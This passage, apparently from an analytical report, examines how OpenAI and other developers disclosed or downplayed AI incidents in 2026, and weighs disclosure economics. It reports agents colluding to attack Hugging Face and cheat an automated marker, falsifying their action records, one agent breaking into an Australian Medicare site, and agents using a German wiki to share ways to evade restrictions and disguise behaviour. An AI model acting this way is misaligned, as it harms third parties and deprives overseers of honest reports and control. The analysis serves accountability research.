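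The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents were looking for ways to cheat the program that marked their work. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and then joined in, though at least one refused. At least a fifth of the agents in the collection showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small falsified entries. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic marker rather than people.

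A developer trying to make the attack look like a harmless malfunction would not have wanted readers to see that reasoning. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information but left these findings in.

The right to redact still limits how much the published version can prove. Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. One redaction they noted concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the internal model responsible for most of the attack. They could not question that model or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

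They also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and siding with other agents too readily, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

The agreed scope is a more serious limit on judging whether OpenAI hides findings. OpenAI and the investigators settled on seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, actions, reasoning and cooperation, and any attempts by the agents to conceal what they did. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the design of the test had contributed. The investigators did not examine the company's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned repairs, or whether the attack was part of a pattern. The agreement also did not cover the earlier message boards that agents had used in training since May.

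The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had wanted investigators to go further, by tracing such behaviour to its causes in training and judging whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thought this could take weeks or months. The agreed inquiry covered the agents rather than the managers and could not establish who had read the June alert, so it neither supports nor undermines OpenAI's claim that the leaders responsible did not know about the board.

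A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* accused OpenAI of demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash. The investigators called the exercise an excellent precedent. Both judgements are reasonable, because OpenAI gave outsiders far more access than it had to but still decided which questions they could ask.

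### The Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had given the agent a research question about spending on medicines, and the agent broke in after the site denied it some information. There is no evidence that it saw any patient's records.

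OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach for almost two months. It began reviewing its models' earlier activity after the attack on Hugging Face, and its security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs these dates from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages released on 23 November.

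OpenAI sent its email at 2.42am to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. On 15 September they confirmed that the site had a security flaw, and they took it offline that evening. Although the data was not very sensitive, OpenAI's delay did practical harm by leaving the agency without warning of a flaw that another intruder could have used.

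The company attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That explanation is partly convincing, since OpenAI's reviewers were searching billions of training and evaluation runs and would not have wanted to send a government a false alarm. But OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning and corrected it later. It had told Hugging Face about its agents' role on the day it made the connection, though by then the whole industry knew about that attack, whereas Services Australia did not know that anyone had broken into its site.

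Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the Australian public first heard about the Medicare case from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese on 24 September. OpenAI was only partly responsible for the last two weeks of silence. The released emails show that officials worried the company might disclose the case before the government was ready. The agency's head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement.

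OpenAI's description of the break-in also changed. In its email of 10 September, it told the agency that it had found no evidence that the model accessed "patient-level records, personal information or credentials" (credentials are passwords and similar keys). Officials repeated that assurance in a briefing for their minister on 18 September. On 24 September, an OpenAI spokesperson told Information Age that the information accessed included health statistics and internal file names. On 28 September, the company published a fuller statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged in the statement that the model had run commands on the site and "retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics".

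The reviewers may have discovered the credentials after 10 September, in which case OpenAI's first notice was mistaken but honest. If the internal record of 12 August already mentioned them, OpenAI misdescribed a finding about its own model to the agency it had harmed. That would meet all three conditions for a suppressed finding if the people who approved the email knew what the record contained. The released documents come from the government's side and can't settle this, but OpenAI's record could.

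Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, travelled to Sydney to answer questions at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reported that Kwon described new measures to prevent a repeat and that Altman did not attend.

### The German wiki

On 4 September 2026, outside researchers revealed that AI agents had taken over a little-used German wiki for programmers that anyone could edit. Starting in May, the agents made more than 15,000 edits and turned the site into a message board, where they shared ways to cheat on tasks, get round OpenAI's restrictions and disguise their behaviour. About half of the agents used names that suggested a link to OpenAI.

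Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the agents' activity for weeks and kept quiet, according to the Reuters report NDTV published as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. Four people said that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look into a broader pattern of such activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation.

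OpenAI confirmed the next day that its agents had used wiki sites as messaging boards. It wrote that its disclosure practices "need to expand for this new phase of model capabilities", according to LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*. The company later said it had not disclosed the activity because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

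Of the 2026 cases, this one best fits the definition of a suppressed finding. OpenAI had a specific finding about what its agents had done, and its explanation makes sense only if someone there had considered the case and decided not to publish it. OpenAI told the public about the finding only after others had made it known.

OpenAI's explanation has some merit, though. On 26 August it had published a long account of agents using improvised message boards, cheating and evading restrictions, so an attentive reader already knew that its models did such things. OpenAI withheld evidence of how far the behaviour had spread. The wiki would have shown readers that the models had also done this on somebody else's public website, with no connection to Hugging Face, and that the problem was therefore wider than one evaluation.

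The omission was worse because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra as "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world" one day before the researchers published. A customer deciding how much to trust that slogan would have wanted to know about the wiki, although nobody has reported that Astra was on it, and Astra could be better behaved than the models that were.

The alleged resistance to a wider investigation would be an example of a weak process rather than a suppressed finding. If lawyers did discourage staff from looking for more cases, OpenAI would have had fewer findings to hide.

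### How long the companies took

Other developers were also slow to disclose incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Google did not confirm a May case involving its Gemini models until September, after press reports. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported incidents months after they happened.

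| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | Company knew | Those affected told | Public knew | First to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI: German wiki | From May | Weeks before 4 September | Unclear | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
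| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol hiding errors | Unclear | 9 July | 16 September | 16 September | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google: Gemini | May | Unclear | Unclear | September | Press |

Part of the delay in disclosing an incident comes from poor monitoring, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Once it has noticed, any further delay is the company's decision, though sometimes a defensible one.

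| Incident | Days before OpenAI noticed | Days from noticing to telling those affected | Days from noticing to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Medicare portal | 54 | 29 | 43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol hiding errors | Unclear | 69 | 69 |

*Calculated from the dates above. The Hugging Face row counts from 11 July to the day OpenAI made the connection, and its last column refers to OpenAI's role.*

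The Medicare case took 97 days to become public, and OpenAI did not know about it for more than half of that time. If OpenAI had noticed at once and then taken just as long to tell anyone, the agency would have heard in mid-July, about eight weeks earlier. If OpenAI had noticed when it did but told the agency the same day, the agency would have heard only four weeks earlier. Better monitoring would therefore have helped more than faster disclosure in this case, but it would also have given OpenAI more incidents to disclose or conceal.

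Nobody can make the same division for Anthropic or Google without knowing when each company discovered its case. Anthropic disclosed its case three to four months after the breaches began. It may have learned of them in April and kept quiet, or found them in July, when OpenAI's admission gave every developer a reason to search its records. Anthropic did at least announce its own case, while Google waited until the press had reported one.

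OpenAI's new framework should shorten the time between noticing a problem and disclosing it, because the company intends to publish cases as it observes them, even before fixing the behaviour. Any employee can flag a case, but senior safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate it. OpenAI has said that it wants to develop more objective criteria with regulators and other developers. Until it does, its own employees will judge which cases are worth reporting, even though the reports could embarrass the company.

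### Estimating what nobody has published

OpenAI has published damaging findings about its own models, so it does not hide everything, but readers cannot tell from those findings whether it has published them all. Someone who reads six reports cannot tell whether the company knows of seven cases or 700.

Biologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Outsiders could adapt the method to a developer's incidents. If the company has disclosed *D* incidents first, outside researchers independently find *F*, and *B* incidents are on both lists, the estimated total is

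*D* × *F* / *B*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has disclosed 12 incidents and researchers searching the internet find ten, three of which the company had already disclosed. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 3, or 40. The two lists together contain 19 different incidents, so about 21 would remain unknown to the public. If the company had already disclosed nine of the researchers' ten, the estimated total would be about 13, and nearly all the incidents would already be public.

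The estimate would not show how many of the missing incidents the company knew about. It would also cover only incidents that leave traces outside the company, such as the edits to the German wiki. Researchers could not have found GPT-5.6 Sol's private reminders by searching the internet. If a company is most open about the incidents that outsiders are likely to find anyway, the method would make it look more candid than it is.

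There are too few cases to do the calculation for OpenAI. Outsiders were the first to reveal both the wiki takeover and an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages. The known cases are a biased sample because journalists prefer stories that a company has not already told, so they may make OpenAI look worse than a full record would. Researchers could correct this by recording every incident they find, including those the company has already announced.

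Even a good estimate for 2026 would be weak evidence about 2024. OpenAI may be more open now than when it launched GPT-4o, because California now forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the attack on Hugging Face brought attention from lawmakers that the company did not face then. Its agents also do far more on the open internet, which creates more incidents and makes them harder to hide. Neither its silence about the wiki nor its frankness about the June alert proves whether managers withheld test results two years earlier. Establishing what OpenAI left out in 2024 would require comparing dated test results from that year with the system cards it published.

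## Can a developer downplay risks without hiding a finding?

A developer downplays a risk when it makes the danger sound smaller to outsiders than its evidence supports. It can do this even if it has no alarming result to hide, for example by sounding confident that a danger is small when it never tested the model for it.

### Three ways to downplay a risk

A company engages in concealment if it hides something alarming that it knows about a model or about a lapse in its procedures. It practises strategic ignorance if it avoids a test because it would rather not know the result. It gives an unsupported assurance if it expresses more confidence than its tests justify.

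Any of these could happen at the launch of Heron, the invented model whose maker promised a biology test.

| Version | What happens at the launch of Heron | Evidence that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Novices do far better with Heron, and the chief executive approves a system card that denies it | The result, proof that he knew of it, and the system card |
| Strategic ignorance | The chief executive cancels the test because he fears the result | Proof that the company could have run the test, and a message or witness showing why he cancelled it |
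| Unsupported assurance | Staff run out of time for the test, and the company announces that Heron is safe | The announcement and a record of the tests behind it |

An unsupported assurance is the easiest for outsiders to prove, because the announcement is public and the system card may show which tests are missing. They don't have to prove bad faith, since customers are relying on a guess even if the chief executive sincerely believes that Heron is harmless. Strategic ignorance is the hardest to prove, because outsiders can't tell whether he cancelled a test because he feared the result or just wanted to launch on time.

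### Why silence can be bad news

Economists have long studied what buyers should conclude when a seller keeps quiet about a product. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. He can say as much or as little as he likes, but he can't lie, because buyers can count the apples later.

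If the seller says a box contains at least six apples, buyers conclude that it contains exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If he says nothing, they assume the box is empty. So he does best to state the true number, even if it is low and he has no competitors. By the same reasoning, a developer that reports only that its model stayed below the High threshold in biology should expect readers to assume the model came close to it.

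Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result in a model of a salesman who may hide facts about his product but not misreport them. Buyers assume that whatever he withholds is unfavourable, so he does best to reveal everything. In a second version, buyers can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and buyers assume that the rest are no better than the worst one he mentioned.

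The second version is closer to a system card. Nobody can read every transcript from months of testing, so even an honest developer has to choose what to include. A cautious reader would assume the unpublished results are no better than the weakest published one.

But Milgrom pointed out that his argument requires buyers to be able to detect concealment, which in effect means they can check a salesman's claim that he has told them everything he knows. Customers of an AI company can't do that, and often don't know whether it ran a particular test at all.

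### When nobody knows whether there was a test

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers might withhold information, such as a profit forecast, that would change the company's share price but not its future earnings. He summarised the mechanism behind his 1985 model and several related ones in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (2015). Sometimes a seller has no information, and buyers can't distinguish him from a seller who is hiding bad news, so the second seller can seem uninformed by staying silent.

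Suppose that a model has a probability *h* of containing a hazard, and that outsiders think there is a probability *t* that the developer tested for it. If the test is always right and the developer always publishes a clean result, the probability of a hazard after silence is

*h* / [1 − *t*(1 − *h*)]

The table uses a starting probability of 20 per cent.

| Chance that the developer ran the test | Chance of a hazard after silence |
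|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 71% |
| 100% | 100% |

*Illustrative figures, calculated from the formula above.*

Grossman's apple seller is in the last row, because everyone knows he has counted. In the first row, silence tells outsiders nothing new.

Readers can learn more from a missing test result when the developer has promised to run the test. While OpenAI was promising to test specially trained versions of its models, a missing result suggested that it had either broken its promise or gotten a bad result. After OpenAI removed that requirement in April 2025, readers could infer much less from a missing result because they had less reason to think that anyone had run the test.

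### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Requiring companies to publish whatever they find could stop them from hiding risks through silence, but it would also give them less reason to look for bad results.

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that a duty to disclose is socially desirable for sellers, even though it leads them to investigate less. A note on a Harvard Law School workshop explains his result with an owner deciding whether to hire a surveyor. If the owner may keep quiet, he can use a good report to raise his price and ignore a bad one, so he spends too much on surveys. If he must disclose the report, he hires a surveyor only when he expects the information to add more to the property's value than the survey costs.

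Polinsky and Shavell (2010) applied the idea to dangerous products in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* and found that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Under mandatory disclosure, customers learn more of what companies know, but companies choose to learn less about the risks.

In an invented example, a test costs a company $5 million. A clean result is worth $10 million because it reassures customers. The test has a 20 per cent chance of revealing a hazard, and disclosing the hazard would cost the company $100 million.

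| Rule | Value of testing to the company | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| It must disclose any result | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 − 5 = −17 | Does not test |
| It may stay silent without penalty | 0.8 × 10 − 5 = 3 | Tests, and publishes only good news |
| It must test and disclose any result | −17, but it has no choice | Tests, and publishes either result |

The example assumes that the test is always right, that the company cares only about its average profit, and that an undiscovered hazard never costs it anything. It also assumes that outsiders don't penalise silence. If customers worked out that the company would certainly test, they would treat silence as bad news, and staying silent would hurt the company. Polinsky and Shavell avoid this problem by assuming that companies have different testing costs that customers can't see, so some silent companies have not tested.

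Their model also leads to a less pessimistic conclusion. In it, companies that must disclose their results still run a test if it is cheap enough, whereas the company in the example would refuse even a free one.

Even under a duty to disclose, the company would test if it could repair hazards easily, so that disclosing one cost it less than 15 instead of 100. It would also test if an undiscovered hazard was certain to cost it more than 85 after release and testing would prevent that loss. A developer that expects lawsuits therefore has a reason to look for faults. That reason is weaker for a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed what the company can pay.

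Fines for hiding results can discourage a company from testing. In the example, the company does better not to test if it expects to pay more than 15 on average for each hazard it hides, but it would disclose a hazard it had already found only if the expected fine was above 100. With an expected fine of 50, the company would therefore not test.

Dye (2017) found another way penalties can backfire, in the published version of *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*. In his model, a seller receives information by chance and may have to compensate buyers for hiding it. As the compensation rises, the seller discloses less often, because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an item whose seller has kept quiet.

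A duty to test avoids much of this problem. The company has to pay for the test whatever it expects to find, so it can't save money by staying ignorant. Even without a duty to disclose, outsiders would know that it had a result and could assume the worst if it stayed silent, as Grossman's buyers do.

It is hard to decide which tests the law should require. Polinsky and Shavell note that US rules required bicycle makers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers had to test their products against a flame for 30 minutes, but did not have to measure how toxic the smoke was. If a law had required only biology and hacking tests, those tests would not have detected ChatGPT's sycophancy.

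The theory also may not fit AI companies well. Bar-Gill and Porat, in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, found that a duty to disclose no longer produces the best outcome when owners know more than buyers even before investigating. Developers are usually in that position, because their staff have worked with a model for some time before its formal tests and may already suspect which tests will go badly.

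### A company in a hurry and a company that would rather not know

The testing example shows that a company can have a motive for strategic ignorance, but not that OpenAI acted on one. Competition can also lead a company to skip tests, even if it has no wish to stay ignorant. If the test in the example delayed a launch and the delay cost 10, the company would lose 7 by testing even if it could keep every bad result secret.

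Most former staff described this kind of haste. Platformer quoted Kokotajlo accusing OpenAI's people of "recklessly racing to be the first there". A developer in a hurry may neglect to check for dangers while sincerely hoping there are none.

The two motives should lead companies to skip different tests. A hurried company will tend to drop slow tests, whatever it expects them to show, and may run them after launch. A company that wants to stay ignorant will drop tests it expects to go badly, including quick ones, and won't return to them later.

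GPT-4o's testing looks more like haste than an attempt to avoid learning about risks. Outside testers kept working after the launch, which is also when an OpenAI researcher obtained the disputed persuasion rating. An executive who didn't want to know how persuasive the model was is unlikely to have wanted that research.

The missing sycophancy test is harder to blame on haste, because Adler estimated that it would have cost almost nothing. But OpenAI may have overlooked the need for the test, which would still be a failure, though not a deliberate one.

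The allegation closest to strategic ignorance is that OpenAI's legal advisers resisted a wider investigation of its agents in 2026, which the company denied. A message warning that a search might turn up incidents OpenAI would have to report would be strong evidence of strategic ignorance, while one explaining that the investigators had more urgent work would be evidence against it.

### What OpenAI's assurances rested on

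An assurance can be literally true and still suggest more testing than took place. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI made several public assurances that can be compared with what is known about the tests.

| Assurance | What would support it | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI provides the "most capable and safest" AI systems (June 2024) | The same safety tests on rivals' models | The statement cited no comparison |
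| OpenAI "didn't cut corners" on GPT-4o (July 2024) | Proof that staff finished the tests and checked the scores | Sources disagreed about whether the checks were complete |
| OpenAI runs evaluations "throughout model training and deployment processes" (March 2025) | A dated list of the tests on each model | Reports of very short testing periods followed in April |
| The restored GPT-4o gives "more balanced responses" (May 2025) | Sycophancy scores for both versions | Altman had publicly called recent updates, including the restored one, too sycophantic |

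"Safest" is the least supported of these claims because it compares OpenAI with every other developer. The statement about GPT-4o's balance may well be true if the comparison is with the version OpenAI had just withdrawn.

OpenAI gave the March 2025 assurance in *How we think about safety and alignment*, and promised "rigorous measurement" in the heading above it. Short tests don't make the assurance false, because a company can test throughout a model's development and still spend only a few days on the last round. But readers would probably have taken "rigorous" to mean more than a few days.

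OpenAI also included several warnings in the same post. It wrote that safety is often harder to measure than abilities such as solving mathematics problems, and that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Readers who noticed these warnings would have had a fairer idea of how much the tests could establish.

### Brundage's objection to the GPT-2 story

Miles Brundage, the former head of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, praised most of that post but objected to its account of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. OpenAI had at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse. In the post, OpenAI cited this as an example of treating systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power" and attributed that approach to an older belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap.

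Brundage had been closely involved in the discussions about releasing GPT-2. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), he denied that a belief in sudden AGI had motivated any of the caution. He said OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, as it now claims to do under the name "iterative deployment". Many security experts thanked the company at the time.

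The reason OpenAI gave in 2019 supports Brundage's account. The Decoder quotes the company's concern that people would use language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". That concern is about misuse and doesn't depend on whether AGI arrives suddenly. Still, other staff may have had reasons that the announcement left out, so Brundage's account does not completely rule out OpenAI's.

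He was more worried about the lesson OpenAI might draw from the story. He thought the post set up a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them", and without it the company keeps releasing products. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

A developer that slows down only when it has strong evidence of danger can end up giving assurances it can't support. It can treat a week of testing that finds nothing as a reason to launch, and the less it tests, the less likely it is to find evidence that would delay the launch.

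But Brundage inferred that standard from one passage. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI wrote that the best time to act is "before risks fully materialize", and that it aims to introduce safeguards early, even for risks that are far from causing harm. OpenAI's conduct is better evidence of which standard it applies than either passage. Brundage accused OpenAI of misrepresenting why it had been careful with GPT-2, not of hiding a result about the model.

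Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that learning from each release works best when a company releases models often and changes little between them. If the next model is very different, he said, the lack of harm from the last one is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

### Misuse and the model's own behaviour

A company might also downplay risk by talking mainly about misuse risk, the danger that someone uses a model to cause harm, for example by planning a cyberattack. It might say less about own-system risk, the danger from how the model itself behaves, such as deceiving its users or escaping from a test. The company may find misuse more comfortable to discuss because the person misusing the model shares the blame.

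OpenAI has publicly discussed risks from its own systems. In a March 2025 post, it listed misuse, misaligned AI and disruption to society as separate kinds of failure, and warned that a misaligned system could undermine human control.

The rushed tests of GPT-4o covered both misuse, such as hacking, and risks from the model itself, such as its ability to copy itself, so weak testing alone doesn't show that a developer gave misuse priority. If a company planned six tests for misuse and four for risks from the model itself, then dropped half of each to meet a deadline, it would have neglected both. Keeping five misuse tests and none of the others would show that it gave misuse priority.

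The sycophantic update is better evidence of a tilt, since OpenAI had apparently given more thought to misuse than to the model's harmful effects on ordinary users. Its launch tests and its investigators were both looking mainly for malicious users, but the problem was a model that flattered ordinary people.

This was an imbalance in which risks OpenAI looked for. It would be downplaying if the company also led outsiders to think the neglected risks were small, for instance by calling a model safe when its launch tests covered only misuse.

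Other evidence points in the opposite direction. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. Goldman and Kahn wrote that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Those are mostly forms of misuse. OpenAI kept AI self-improvement in the framework, which is largely a worry about losing control of AI.

Here too, the former staff had different concerns. Leike and Saunders worried about controlling future systems, while Aschenbrenner feared theft by foreign governments. Adler's specially trained models are mainly for finding out what an attacker could do. A fair test of this imbalance would compare the staff time and computing power OpenAI spent on each kind of risk with how serious it privately thought each was.

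### The charge that companies exaggerate

Some people think AI companies have the opposite fault and exaggerate danger to attract publicity, because saying a product might be too powerful to release makes it sound very good.

This suspicion dates back at least to GPT-2. When OpenAI withheld the full model in 2019, it gave a few news organisations limited access to a demonstration. Nolan reports that many academic researchers thought OpenAI's warnings were overblown or disingenuous, and that some wondered whether it was all a publicity stunt. One AI publication wrote an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model. The company released a partial version and, months later, the full one.

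OpenAI's 2025 account of its "outsized caution" partly supports what those critics said about the size of the risk, but not what they said about the motive. Brundage says the company was careful because it didn't yet know how people would misuse the model. Caution under uncertainty can look like exaggeration afterwards, especially if the danger never appears. But inviting journalists to try the model did generate publicity, even if it also had other purposes.

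A company that exaggerates risks in one place can still downplay them in another. It can issue general warnings about AI while reassuring customers about the product it is selling. In July 2023, OpenAI warned that AI much smarter than people could lead to human extinction. Less than a year later, it told the New York Times that it was proud of providing the "safest" AI systems. The two statements are compatible because the warning was about a future system and the reassurance was about products already on sale. Such a warning drives away few customers, and it may persuade some people that the company is unusually responsible.

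Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, told Nolan that the March 2025 post was "a way to hype AGI" and also an excuse to release products without making sure they were safe.

Judging whether a company exaggerates or downplays risks requires comparing its statements about a particular model with the tests of that model. GPT-2 is a possible case of exaggeration because OpenAI was warning about a model it had already built. OpenAI's warnings about superintelligence can't show whether it was too reassuring about GPT-4o.
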